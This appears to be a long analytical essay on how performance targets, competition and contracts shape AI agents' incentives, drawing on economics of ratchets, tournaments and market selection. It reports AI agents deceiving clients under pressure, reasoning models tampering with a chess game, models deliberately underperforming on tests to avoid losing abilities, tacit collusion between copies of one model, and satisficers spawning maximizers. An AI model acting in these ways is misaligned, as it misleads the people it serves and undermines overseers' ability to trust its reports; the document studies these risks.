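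They call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that persists because no alternative does better against it. That claim goes beyond the experiment, in which agents revised their instructions only once. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor who counted the false claims. The win rates may depend on what persuades GPT-4o in particular, and a client that could check references would probably be much harder to deceive.

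An agent that must be chosen over a single rival has a finish-first target, so the setting comes close to the question. But the experiment has no condition without a rival. In such a condition, the client could hire any bidder that met a fixed standard. If the agents still deceived the client just as often, the cause would be the client's inability to check their claims. If deception fell only when an agent could honestly meet the standard, the cause would be the target's difficulty.

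*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied language models that compete for audiences. According to Li and colleagues' summary, tuning a model for competitive success made its output both more effective and more deceptive. The tuning rewarded whatever won more of the audience and set no level that counted as enough, so the study is evidence about maximizers under competition rather than about agents with rising targets.

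An agent given a numeric performance target is closer to the satisficer in the argument, even without a rival. ODCV-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, gives agents workplace scenarios with a numeric target and rules that stand in the way of reaching it, then records whether they break the rules. Because the scenario sets the target, the benchmark can show how a demanding target affects agents, but not whether it matters that the target came from a competitor.

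Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of pressures in *DECEPEVAL*. They wrote 1,532 tasks in two versions with the same facts and tools, one neutral and one with an added inducement to deceive. In some tasks, a tool reports that a file does not exist, and the agent can either admit this or claim to have downloaded the file. All nine models deceived more often with the inducement in all three types of task. On average, the rate rose by 42 percentage points when agents reported tool results, by 28 in coding and by 56 in long tasks with many steps.

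Some of the largest increases in deception came from models that had looked honest. In the long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of neutral cases and almost 100% of induced ones, while Claude Opus 5 went from 58% to 83%. Grok was therefore the more honest model only in the neutral cases. This supports the earlier point that testing an agent at an easy target is a poor guide to its behaviour once the target rises.

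The comparison between models pools inducements that include threats, deadlines, rewards, rankings, weak oversight and conflicting demands, not all of which involve targets. A ranking against other agents comes closest to a target set by rivals. Xu and colleagues could use their design to isolate the effect of rankings by comparing tasks with a ranking, tasks with a fixed pass mark of equal difficulty and neutral tasks. They could also vary whether the agent can pass honestly, since the sharpest prediction of the gambling example is that behaviour changes when the agent no longer can.

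In 2025, researchers found that some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tampered with the game when they played a much stronger chess engine. They had practically no chance of winning honestly, so they may have tampered because the rival's level was out of reach. The tampering could also be ordinary specification gaming. Testing the same models against an engine they can beat would help separate these explanations. If they tampered just as often, the rival's strength would not be the cause.

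### An experiment that would isolate the target

A direct test would vary the target and the competition separately. The simplest version has four conditions, all with the same model, products and customers.

| | With a rival | Without a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | The rival improves, but the target stays at 60 | The agent works alone with a target of 60 |
| Rising target | The target equals the rival's last result | The agent works alone and receives the same rising targets as a pre-set plan |

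The condition at the bottom right is the important control because each solitary agent would receive exactly the same sequence of targets as a partner agent in the condition to its left, making the targets equally hard to reach. If misconduct and gambling rose equally in both conditions, a rising target would be enough to cause them. If they rose only with a rival, either the source of the target or the competition that came with it would matter. Comparing the two conditions with a fixed target would show the effect of competition alone.

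A rival can take the agent's customers, so the researchers would have to either impose the same loss of customers on the solitary agents or have the rival sell in a separate market and show the agent only the rival's results. The second option is cleaner because the rival could then affect the agent only through the target.

Researchers should also offer the agents a choice between a certain 90 and a 30% chance of 120, at targets from 60 to 130. A maximizer would always take the safe plan. An agent that cares only about reaching the target would switch to the risky plan once the target passed 90, and would have no reason to prefer either plan once it passed 120. Language models have no scoring rule that researchers can inspect, so the target at which they switch would help show how they treat a shortfall.

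If emails were independent of each other, the test would need about 480 per condition to detect a rise in misaligned emails from 12.6% to 19%, the effect Li and colleagues found for a counterparty's misconduct. This assumes a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Each simulation in their study produced about 130 emails, so four simulations per condition would be enough. But emails from the same agent tend to resemble each other, so the test would need several times as many simulations. Researchers would also have to repeat it with several models because conduct varies so much between them.

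## Performance-linked contracts

Many operators run an agent for a client, and the client may write the agent's target into their contract. Under a performance-linked contract, payment or renewal depends on measured results. The client might pay a bonus for results above a target and deduct money for results below it, or give a prize to whichever supplier does best. With bonuses and deductions, the level of the target doesn't change what one more unit earns, but the rule for resetting the target does, because success this year may make next year's bonus harder to earn.

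### Ten extra units

Suppose two producers, A and B, each make 100 units a year and have a target of 100. Their client pays a bonus of 1 for each unit above the target and deducts 1 for each unit below it. Either producer could make 10 extra units this year, at a cost of 4 in extra effort, and go back to 100 next year. If the target never changed, a producer that did this would gain 10 − 4 = 6.

Now suppose the client uses an own-history target, equal to the producer's last result. A earns 10 this year by making 110, but its target next year is 110, so it loses 10 when it goes back to 100. The gain and loss cancel out, leaving A worse off by 4, the cost of the effort. Making 110 every year doesn't help, because A earns the bonus only once and pays for the effort every year.

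Under a rival-set target, A's target next year is whatever B makes this year. A loses nothing later by making extra units, but those units raise B's target to 110. The table shows what each producer gains or loses over the two years.

| | B makes 10 extra | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A makes 10 extra | A −4, B −4 | A +6, B −10 |
| A holds back | A −10, B +6 | A 0, B 0 |

A and B are each 6 better off making the extra units, whatever the other does, so a rival-set target gives them the same incentive as a fixed one. But if both make the extra units, each loses its bonus the following year because of the other's success. If both hold back, they keep their easy targets and save the effort. The client prefers that both make the extra units, since it gets 20 more units and recovers all the bonuses a year later.

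### Holding back when success raises the target

Holding back to avoid higher targets is an older problem than performance contracts for software. Bhaskar (2014) traces it to Soviet planning, where a factory that met or exceeded its plan received a higher target in later years. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, models the factory's choice as a trade-off between a higher reward now and higher targets later.

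The size of this effect is easy to work out for a simple rule. Suppose the client closes a share λ of the gap between the producer's target and its result each year, and the producer could earn interest at a rate r on its money. One extra unit this year raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on. In today's money, these increases cost the producer λ / (r + λ), so it keeps only:

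r / (r + λ)

of each unit of bonus. With an interest rate of 10% and a target that adjusts fully each year (λ = 1), it keeps about 9%, and the 10 extra units are worth 0.91. If the target closes only a fifth of the gap each year, it keeps a third, which still doesn't cover the cost of 4. Frequent reviews make things worse. If the client resets the target fully every month, the interest between reviews is under 1%, and so is the share of the bonus that the producer keeps.

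In Weitzman's model, the producer knows in advance how the planner will revise its target. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, dropped this assumption because planners seldom commit to future terms. In their two-period model, the firm knows whether its productivity is high or low, but the planner does not. The planner chooses new terms after seeing the firm's first-period result.

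Suppose a firm earns 1 per unit, and making y units costs a weak firm y²/200 and a strong firm y²/400. The weak firm's profit is highest at 100 units, where it makes 50, and the strong firm's is highest at 200 units, where it makes 100. Next year, the planner will charge the firm a fixed fee equal to the profit it thinks the firm can make. If the strong firm makes 200 units this year, the planner recognises that it is strong and charges it 100, which leaves it with nothing next year. If it makes only 100 units, it earns 75 this year, which is 25 less, but the planner takes it for a weak firm and charges 50, so it keeps 50 next year. The strong firm therefore gains by holding back if next year's money is worth more than half of this year's.

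Freixas and colleagues show that all, some or none of the strong firms may imitate weak ones, depending on how the cost of concealment compares with the later gain. The planner can make imitation more expensive by paying a higher rate per unit in the first period. Sometimes the planner does better to offer terms that only strong firms will accept, even though it would want both kinds to produce if it dealt with them only once.

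A planner that could commit to future terms would do at least as well as one that couldn't, because it could promise to do whatever it would have done anyway. Freixas and colleagues suggest that planners rarely commit because a promise may not be credible, a successor may ignore it, and a plan that covers everything the planner might learn later takes a lot of work to write. An AI company's client has much the same difficulty if the contract lasts a year and the client can ask for anything at renewal.

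### Prizes for the best result

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, studied pay that depends only on who does better. Two workers compete for a winner's prize W₁ and a smaller loser's prize W₂. Each chooses a level of skill μ, which costs C(μ) to acquire, and produces μ plus or minus some luck. Each worker adds skill until the cost of one more unit equals the prize gap times the extra chance of winning:

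C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

Here g(0) is the probability density of a tie in luck, so it measures how much one more unit of skill raises the chance of winning. Effort depends only on the gap between the prizes, while their level affects whether workers enter. If a unit of output is worth 1 and each worker's luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 units, a gap of about 35 gives the same incentive as paying 1 for every unit. If the standard deviation doubles, the gap must double too.

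For workers who don't mind risk, prizes of the right size lead to the efficient amount of skill, just as paying them the full value of each unit they produce does. Lazear and Rosen add that a fixed standard can do this too, if the employer pays one amount to workers below it and a larger amount to those above it. So a client can get effort from its supplier without basing the target on rivals' performance. The main advantage of comparing suppliers is that it may be easier to see which of two did better than to measure exactly how well each did.

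The result depends on assumptions that a contract for an AI agent may not meet. It assumes that the contest happens once, so neither worker holds back to keep a future target low. It assumes that the workers choose their skill without knowing their opponent, and that they neither communicate nor collude. Luck must also matter enough, because if it hardly matters, a tiny advantage decides the contest and there may be no pair of efforts that neither worker wants to change.

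### Prices that depend on other firms' costs

A local monopoly, such as a water company, has little reason to cut its costs if the regulator sets its price to cover them. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposes basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms instead.

Suppose two companies each supply 1,000 units to their own town, at a cost of 10 per unit. The regulator allows each a price equal to the *other's* cost plus 1. Either company can cut its cost to 9 through effort that costs it 600. The cut saves it 1,000 and doesn't affect its own price, so it gains 400 whatever the other company does. Both therefore make the cut, and the price in both towns falls from 11 to 10. If each company's price were its own cost plus 1, the cut would lower its revenue by 1,000, cancel the saving and leave it 600 worse off.

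Shleifer proved that in equilibrium each firm chooses the socially efficient amount of cost reduction, provided the firms are identical or differ only in ways that the regulator can observe and correct for. Regulators have applied the idea to Japanese railways, Norwegian buses and British water companies. Shleifer notes that it resembles the way Medicare, the US health insurance programme, pays hospitals for each type of case.

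The firms must also act independently. If they agree not to cut costs, each earns 1,000 a year, compared with 400 if both cut them. Customers in each town then pay 1,000 more, and the outcome is inefficient. The firms face the same situation as A and B in the earlier table.

Such an agreement is not always easy to reach. Tangerås (2002), in *Collusion-proof yardstick competition*, analysed firms that must make their deal before they learn their private information and cannot communicate afterwards. In that setting, collusion harms society only if the firms can commit to paying each other. *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (2017) finds that adding more identical firms may make collusion easier, contrary to the usual expectation, and that this effect was stronger in a laboratory experiment than in theory. According to the same theory, differences in firm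 size should make collusion harder.

If A and B compete year after year, they may both hold back without payments or even an agreement. Suppose each holds back as long as the other does, and makes 10 extra units every year once the other breaks the pattern. A producer that breaks it gains 6 that year and 6 the next, because its target still reflects its rival's restraint, and then loses 4 every year. It does better to keep holding back if next year's money is worth at least 78% of this year's. Most firms would meet that condition, and with monthly reviews nearly all would. The producers need to see each other's results, but a client that bases targets on rivals' results may reveal those results when it announces new targets. Dixon's firms, which aimed for average profits, also ended up colluding without communicating.

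### Branch managers and their peers

*Ratcheting and the Role of Relative Target Setting* (Aranda, Arellano and Davila, 2014) gives the most detailed picture of a company that resets each unit's targets using both the unit's own results and its peers'. The company is a travel retailer that IESE Business School wrote about. The working-paper version, *Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting* (2013), covers 1,105 yearly observations of the retailer's branches between 2002 and 2006.

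Bonuses made up 10% to 20% of branch employees' pay. Half of the bonus rose in proportion to sales of certain products relative to the target. The other half depended on profit, and it paid nothing below 70% of the target and stopped rising above 130%. Regional directors set the sales targets by judgement rather than by formula, after talks with branch managers.

When the researchers looked only at each branch's own record, beating the old target by 10% went with a new target about 9.6 percentage points higher, while missing it by 10% went with one only 3.3 points lower. This is close to a one-way rule, although more than a quarter of branches had their targets cut in a typical year. The researchers then also compared each branch's old target per employee with the average sales per employee of branches in its region. A branch whose old target had been 10% below its peers' average result got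 a new target about 5 points higher, other things equal. With this comparison included, the effect of a branch beating its own target by 10% fell from 9.6 to 7.3 points.

Peers' results also affected how much directors raised a target after a branch beat it. The increase was smaller if the target was already high for the branch's region. Aranda and colleagues argue that this gives staff less reason to hold back, but they did not measure whether anybody held back. They also warn against generalising the size of the effects beyond the company they studied.

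Their estimates make collusion between branches look unlikely. In 2006 the company had 361 branches in 13 regions, or about 28 per region. If one branch sells 10% more, the regional average rises by less than 0.4%, which would raise each neighbour's target by about 0.2 points, too little for a manager to notice, let alone retaliate against. Two AI suppliers that serve the same client are much closer to A and B.

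Rising targets after success do not prove that people hold back. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) used nine annual surveys of senior managers and executives, from 2011 to 2019, to distinguish rising targets from holding back. Targets rose after good results, but managers who had done well found their next target easier, so the researchers rejected the claim that higher targets were discouraging effort. They also show that the tests in earlier studies can detect holding back where there is none. The pattern was stronger where firms could make credible long-term commitments, much as the theory of Freixas and colleagues would suggest.

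Holding back is easier to see in the laboratory. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found that workers often held back when they had no alternative employer, but almost never did once firms competed to hire them. Competing to hire workers is different from competing on performance. A worker who can leave has less to fear from a firm that responds to high output with tougher terms. Similarly, an AI company with many possible clients has less reason to hide what its agent can do than one that depends on a single large client.

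### AI agents sold by result

Some companies now charge for what an AI agent achieves instead of how much their clients use it. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, has charged $0.99 for each conversation that its Fin agent resolves. Zendesk, a competitor, also charges for automated resolutions, and the start-up Sierra charges when its agent reaches an outcome agreed with the client. Salesforce launched its Agentforce agents at $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent solved the problem.

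None of these published prices depends on how well competing agents do. But large clients negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly private, so list prices are weak evidence of how often clients tie an agent's target to its rivals' results.

A fee per resolved case sets no target, so no number of resolutions counts as enough. The seller earns as much from the 900th case as from the 600th and would like the agent to resolve every case it can. The client also depends on how "resolved" is defined. Intercom's definition has included conversations in which the customer leaves without asking for more help, and some of those customers may have given up. An agent that maximizes resolutions could therefore raise its count by being tiresome to deal with. Faulty measures like this one make limited targets attractive.

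A performance guarantee adds a target. Suppose a client has 1,000 cases a month, and the seller charges $0.99 for each case its agent resolves. The seller promises to resolve 60% of them and refunds $5 for each case below that. If the agent can resolve 80%, doing so earns the seller another $198 a month. But if the client then raises the guarantee to 80%, a single later month at 70% costs the seller $500 in refunds. A cautious seller might prefer to stay at 60%.

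Benchmarking clauses, long used in contracts for outsourced computing, are the closest contract terms to a target set by rivals. Such a clause lets the client hire an outside firm to compare the supplier's prices or service with those of similar suppliers, and may oblige the supplier to match them. If a seller accepts one for its AI agent, a competitor's success can raise the seller's target, though its own success no longer does so directly. The seller then has the same incentives as producer A and can lose money even if its agent gets no worse.

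### Whether an agent would hold back

The seller, not the agent, receives the fee, so the seller can hold back most simply by giving its agent a lower target. Current models can follow such an instruction closely. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that they could prompt language models to aim for specific scores on capability tests, including scores well below what the models could achieve. An exact target suits this purpose better than a stop rule, because an agent with a stop rule tends to overshoot and so reveal what it can do.

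An agent might also hold back without being told to, if it expects good results to have consequences that conflict with its goals. In 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gave models an arithmetic test along with documents about what would happen afterwards. In one version, a high score would lead the developers to remove the model's arithmetic ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 scored lower in that version than when the documents gave them a reason to do well. Other models showed no clear difference.

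The experiment resembles a target ratchet because success now leads to a penalty later, but losing an ability is a much more drastic penalty than a higher target. It shows that some models can link a test score to its consequences when the documents spell them out. It doesn't show how often agents do so in ordinary work, where they would have to infer the client's rule for resetting targets and care about results months away.

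An agent that could earn 100 but stops at 60 may be satisficing, or it may be holding back to keep its next target low. To tell which, a client could run the agent twice with the same target, telling it once that its result will set the next target and once that it won't. A satisficer would perform the same both times, while an agent that holds back would do worse when its result counts towards the next target.

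### When the rivals are copies of one model

Companies that sell competing agents often build them on the same model, so a client that compares two suppliers may be comparing two copies of that model. In some ways this suits a yardstick well, because Shleifer's result assumes identical firms and the copies come close to that. An update to the model improves both agents at once, so each supplier gets a better agent along with its higher target.

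But the comparison can reveal a level of performance only if at least one of the agents reaches it. If both stop at 60, the client will conclude that 60 is normal, even if the model could reach 90. The copies don't need to communicate for this to happen, because they may respond to the same situation in the same way.

The likeness also changes the reasoning behind the table for A and B. Making the extra units is better for A *whatever B does*, but if B is certain to do the same as A, the only possible outcomes are −4 each if both make them and 0 each if both hold back. An agent that took this into account would hold back. If the two agents make the same choice only with probability p, A can expect 6 − 10p from making the extra units and −10(1 − p) from holding back. Holding back looks better once p exceeds 80%.

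Decision theorists disagree about whether A should reason like this. Some think A should make the extra units regardless, because its choice doesn't cause B's. Others think A should treat its own choice as evidence of what B will do. It is also unclear whether p is high in practice, because language models choose partly at random and two companies will give their agents different instructions, tools and customer data. A client can lower p further by including agents built on other models in the comparison, though different models may still have learned similar habits from similar training data.

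Prizes raise the opposite concern, that incentives will be too strong. When two copies perform almost equally and luck varies little, a small edge decides who wins. If the standard deviation of luck in Lazear and Rosen's example falls from 10 to 1, the prize gap of 35 gives ten times the incentive to gain another unit. A client that renews only its best supplier's contract may then get far more effort than the extra units are worth, and a supplier may try to win by defining "resolved" generously.

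Copies of the same model do remove one cause of holding back. In the model of Freixas and colleagues, the strong firm gains by imitating a weak one only because the planner can't observe its productivity. A client that can rent the same AI model as its supplier can test it on its own cases and see roughly what it can do. The supplier then knows more than the client only about what it has added, such as its instructions and its links to the client's systems, and has reason to hide only that.

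## Fixed targets and the pressure to abandon them

The simplest way to stop a target from rising is to fix it. An agent whose target stays at 60 can choose among the same five campaigns however much its rivals earn, and it has no reason to hold back, because good results don't make its next target harder. But the operator can change the target at any time, customers can leave for an agent that earns more, and the agent may still use extreme means to meet a modest target.

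### An operator's reasons to change its mind

Suppose an operator sets the target at 60 so that its agent never has to run the misleading campaign that earns 100. A rival then starts to earn 90 a month. Each rise of 10 in the target brings in another 5 a month on average, and the agent can still meet any target below 100 with an honest campaign. The extra earnings appear in next month's accounts, while complaints and fines come later, if at all. So at every review, even an operator that sincerely meant to keep the target at 60 has a reason to raise it. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because the choice that looked best in advance no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out.

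A contract doesn't necessarily keep the target fixed. If the operator promises its client never to raise the target, and the client also profits from higher earnings, the two can agree to drop the promise as soon as a rival pulls ahead. Such a promise holds only if breaking it harms someone who can penalize the operator. The customers whom the agent might mislead would be harmed, but they have no say in the contract.

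### Piece rates at Lincoln Electric

Factories that pay by the piece have the same problem. A worker who finds a faster way to do a job shows the firm that it could pay less for each piece. A piece rate isn't a target, though, since no amount of output counts as enough.

Suppose a firm pays a worker $1 for each part he makes, and each part is worth $1.50 to the firm. He makes 100 parts a day, then finds a way to make 150 by working harder, which he would do for an extra $20 a day. If the rate stays at $1, he earns $50 more a day and the firm gains $25. If the firm cuts the rate to 67 cents, it saves a further $50 a day, but the worker is back to earning $100 for harder work. He and his colleagues will then keep their next discovery to themselves. If they would otherwise have made one such discovery a year, each on a different job, the firm is ahead for the first few years, breaks even after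 five and is worse off after that than if it had kept the $1 rate. A manager who expects to move on within five years gains by cutting the rate.

Lincoln Electric, a maker of arc-welding equipment in Cleveland, is the usual example of a firm that resisted this temptation. It has paid by the piece since 1915, and according to a University of Alberta timeline, its rates change after technological changes. On that reading, a worker's rate can fall because of a new machine but not because of the worker's own effort. However, PBS's *Cleveland company welds job security with profits* describes the rate as "forever being cut" to reflect productivity improvements, which could include the workers' own discoveries. A worker told PBS that nobody wants a lower rate, but that there is usually a reason and the system is fair enough. Lincoln did not freeze its rates, but its workers have continued to believe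 that it cuts them for acceptable reasons.

Several arrangements support that belief. Workers elect an advisory board, which the teaching notes *Working and careers at Lincoln Electric* describe as a way for them to tell managers directly about mistakes that could destroy trust and bring back the ratchet effect. The president can veto the board's decisions. Lincoln has also guaranteed the jobs of full-time workers with at least three years' service, as Time's *Lincoln Electric* reported during a downturn when the company was cutting overtime and temporary staff. These workers needn't fear that working faster will make them or their colleagues redundant.

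The company also puts a third of its earnings into a bonus pool for its employees. If a lower piece rate saves it $300 and nothing else changes, $100 goes back to the staff. These bonuses have been large. In 1944, Fortune's *Mr. Lincoln's formula* reported that they had exceeded salaries in each of the previous three years, and Solman's *The No-Layoff Company* (2011) put average pay at almost $70,000.

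These sources are journalism and teaching material about a successful company, and firms that went bankrupt after making similar promises attract fewer articles. According to the University of Alberta, Lincoln itself guaranteed employment only to its US workers, about 3,300 of its more than 9,000 workers in 2009.

Lincoln's workers can also punish a broken promise by slowing down, but a satisficing agent tries to meet whatever target it receives. Any penalty for raising the target therefore has to come from outside the agent.

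Lincoln's reason for changing rates is easier to copy. An operator could raise the target only when the agent's own options improve, not when a rival succeeds. If a new AI model improves those options and the target rises by the same amount, the agent has as many acceptable campaigns as before. The operator could measure the improvement by running the old and new models on the same cases. But unlike a target tied to an outside standard, this rule relies on the operator to judge its own case honestly.

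### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Some promises AI developers have made about their own conduct face similar pressure. Anthropic had pledged to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

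Although this is a developer's commitment rather than an agent's target, it changed in the way the argument predicts for targets. The old condition depended only on Anthropic's safeguards, while the new one also depends on how close its competitors are. There is a serious argument for the change, since a careful developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But at most one company can be well ahead of all the others, so if every developer adopted the same condition, at most one would ever have to pause, and in a close race none would.

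Anthropic had also written the pledge and could rewrite it. Nobody outside the company could make a change expensive, as Lincoln's workers can.

### Customers who switch

An operator that keeps its target at 60 can still lose its customers. Its agent earns 80 a month on average, while a maximizer earns 100. A client that expects to need an agent for a year gains 240 by switching, so it will switch if the move costs less than that. The market then has one more maximizer and one fewer satisficer, even though nobody has raised a target, because the pressure now acts through clients' choice of agent.

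Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether markets select maximizers in this way. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that firms survive by making profits, whether or not they try to make the largest ones. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If the petrol moves to another road, a different group of travellers can move again, although nobody has changed course.

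Alchian also stressed that a firm only has to beat its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. Ten satisficers with a target of 60 could therefore share a market indefinitely, as long as no maximizer enters it. Fixed targets are safest where every seller has one, but even there a single maximizing newcomer can threaten them.

He also warned against reading too much into survival. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. By the same reasoning, an agent that has kept its clients for years may have been lucky.

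### Satisficing firms under selection

The economist Sidney Winter extended the argument by modelling firms that satisfice in a competitive industry. In *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (1971), he asks whether selection can make such an industry behave as if its firms were maximizing. Blume and Easley explain in their survey of the debate, *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), that firms in the models Winter developed, partly with Richard Nelson, grow by reinvesting their earnings. Profit maximizers' earnings grow fastest, so they eventually dominate.

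Suppose a satisficer and a maximizer start with the same capacity, and each uses its profit to add more. Each unit of capacity costs 50 a month to run, and adding another costs 1,000. The satisficer earns an average of 80 per unit each month, so it makes a profit of 30 and grows by 3% a month. The maximizer earns 100, makes 50 and grows by 5%. The satisficer's share of their combined capacity falls from a half to a third after three years and to 9% after ten. It never loses money and it grows every month, but most customers end up with the maximizer.

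Selection can be harsher when growth drives prices down. For example, an industry might have ten production methods, which cost 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per unit. Each firm keeps its method unless it loses money, in which case it tries another at random. Its target is fixed at breaking even. When the price is 75, seven methods avoid a loss. Firms with cheap methods make profits and expand, which lowers the price. At 45 only four methods avoid a loss, and at 15 only the cheapest does. Every surviving firm then uses the method a maximizer would choose, although its target is still only to break even.

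This result requires that some firm find the cheapest method and expand enough to move the price. If the cheapest producer can serve only a few customers, the price stays higher and worse methods survive. Blume and Easley add that selection can work only on behaviour that already exists, so a market without maximizers can't select them. Nelson and Winter's version also holds prices fixed and gives all firms the same technology, which guarantees that one kind of firm is always the fittest. Blume and Easley found that when prices respond to firms' growth, the market may never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

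### Why maximizers may not survive

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) raises a more basic objection. In its model, a firm's earnings are partly random, its owner decides how much to pay out as dividends, and the firm fails if its capital runs out. A firm that maximizes the present value of its dividends is certain to fail eventually.

Money kept in a firm isn't paid to its owners. Each extra unit of capital adds less than the one before, so above some level keeping more isn't worthwhile, and a profit maximizer pays out the excess. Its capital therefore never exceeds that level, and a long enough run of losses will eventually wipe it out.

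A hypothetical firm gains 1 each month with a probability of 60% and otherwise loses 1. If money is worth 2.5% less for each month the owner waits, the best policy is to hold a reserve of 5 and pay out anything above it. A firm that does this lasts about 74 months on average. A second firm also starts with 5 but pays out only 0.1 a month, half its expected profit, and keeps the rest. It has roughly a two-in-three chance of never failing, but its dividends are worth less than 4 in today's money, compared with about 7.5 for the first firm.

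Dutta and Radner show that a firm that does not maximize profits can still find funding if the market rate of return is below what the best firms could pay. If new firms vary enough, almost all the survivors after a long time will be firms that did not maximize profits, even if new maximizers keep arriving.

Selection can also favour non-maximizers when firms are large enough to affect each other. Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm may improve its chances of survival by giving up some profit if this hurts its competitors more. In the earlier example of copied output, the firm that expanded lost 100 while its rival lost 400.

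These results undermine the claim that markets always select maximizers, but they offer limited reassurance to an operator with a fixed target. Firms last in Dutta and Radner's model by keeping large reserves, and an agent that stops at 60 may not be building any. Firms in the model also disappear only through bankruptcy, whereas a client that compares agents every month replaces one that earns 80 long before its seller goes bankrupt. Replacement puts the most pressure on fixed targets where clients can see results easily and switch cheaply. A satisficer can last where switching is expensive or clients are satisfied with 80.

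### A market of language models

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested selection on AI agents directly. Each simulated market had 20 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, which involved multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other.

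Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer. In one market, they were fined 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid no fines but were charged 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers created a replacement by picking one of the five most profitable survivors at random and having the model rewrite its prompt with some variation. In a third, neutral condition, there were no payments, and the researchers replaced two random agents in each round. They ran each condition ten times.

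| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% and 94% | 312 and 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% and 10% | 309 and 160 |
| Neutral | 38% and 67% | 310 and 383 |

The agents did not know how the market paid, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have adapted their behaviour on purpose. The populations changed because some prompts survived and spread. In the market that charged for tokens, prompts came to include lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of that market's ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from one original agent.

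Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, although nobody had penalized it, because a model that writes out fewer steps makes more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82. A market can therefore unintentionally remove a quality if that quality requires something the market charges for.

Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, from 38% to 67%. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting, as well as selection, may favour more careful prompts. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the market with fines than in the neutral condition, but token use was not significantly higher.

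The fines imply a fixed standard for staying in the market. An agent that is right 80% of the time breaks even, since it earns 100 a round and pays an average of 100 in fines, but the average agent ended at 94%. The researchers chose parents from the most profitable agents, not from all those that broke even, so an agent had to outperform its rivals to be copied. The drift seen in the neutral condition may also have contributed to the higher accuracy.

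These agents had no targets, so the experiment is evidence about replacement but not about how satisficers respond to it. But in many deployed agents, an instruction to stop at 60 would be a line in the prompt, and the experiment's rewriting instruction allowed the model to add or remove constraints. If prompts without the line earned more, their copies would probably spread until few agents had it, even if nobody set out to remove it. The same could happen to an instruction to check for customer complaints, since checking uses tokens. Pilgrim and colleagues tested only one model on one kind of task, and their agents did not trade or communicate. They see bankruptcy and copying as a simplified version of how operators drop agents that perform badly and imitate those that do well.

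### Satisficers that build maximizers

Even if the operator and the customers leave the target alone, the agent may not stay within its spirit. Stuart Armstrong's argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* starts from a comparison. Let U be what the agent is supposed to achieve. Then, in general:

E[U if a maximizer of U exists] ≥ E[U if a satisficer of U exists]

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So if a satisficer could reach its target through some complicated plan, it could also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer, which would then work out the plan. This may be easier for an agent that can rewrite its own code. Armstrong allows one exception, when others penalize an agent specifically for being a maximizer.

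The inequality implies that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer whenever remaining a satisficer is, but not that the satisficer prefers to become one. With a target of 60, the agent can run an ordinary campaign and stop. Whether it considers rewriting itself depends on the order in which it examines its options.

In some cases, though, becoming a maximizer is the only acceptable option. A commenter on the post described a game show in which Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9, because they meet her target, so her expected result is (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and expect (8 + 10) / 2 = 9, so Sally can meet her target only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

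In the example, Sally has no reason to change at a target of 8.5, but she does at 9. Above 9, nothing she can do meets the target.

Armstrong later qualified his argument in a note added to the post. He credited the example and pointed out that a satisficer that chooses a whole strategy in advance would not need to rewrite itself. Sally could decide before the toss to refuse the first prize. In many situations such an agent would already behave as a maximizer. Another commenter replied that it would still differ from a maximizer when several strategies met the target, since it could then choose among them by another rule, such as picking the mildest.

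An agent that can't change its own code might still build or hire a maximizer. A sales agent with a target of 60 could tell another program to sell as much as possible, which is a shorter instruction than one that explains when to stop. The expected earnings exceed 60, so the plan satisfies the stop rule, and the other program may keep selling after the first agent has finished. An operator can require the agent to pass on its own target whenever it delegates, but the discussion under Armstrong's post suggests that it is hard to write a rule that excludes every way of building a maximizer.

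### Designs with an exact target

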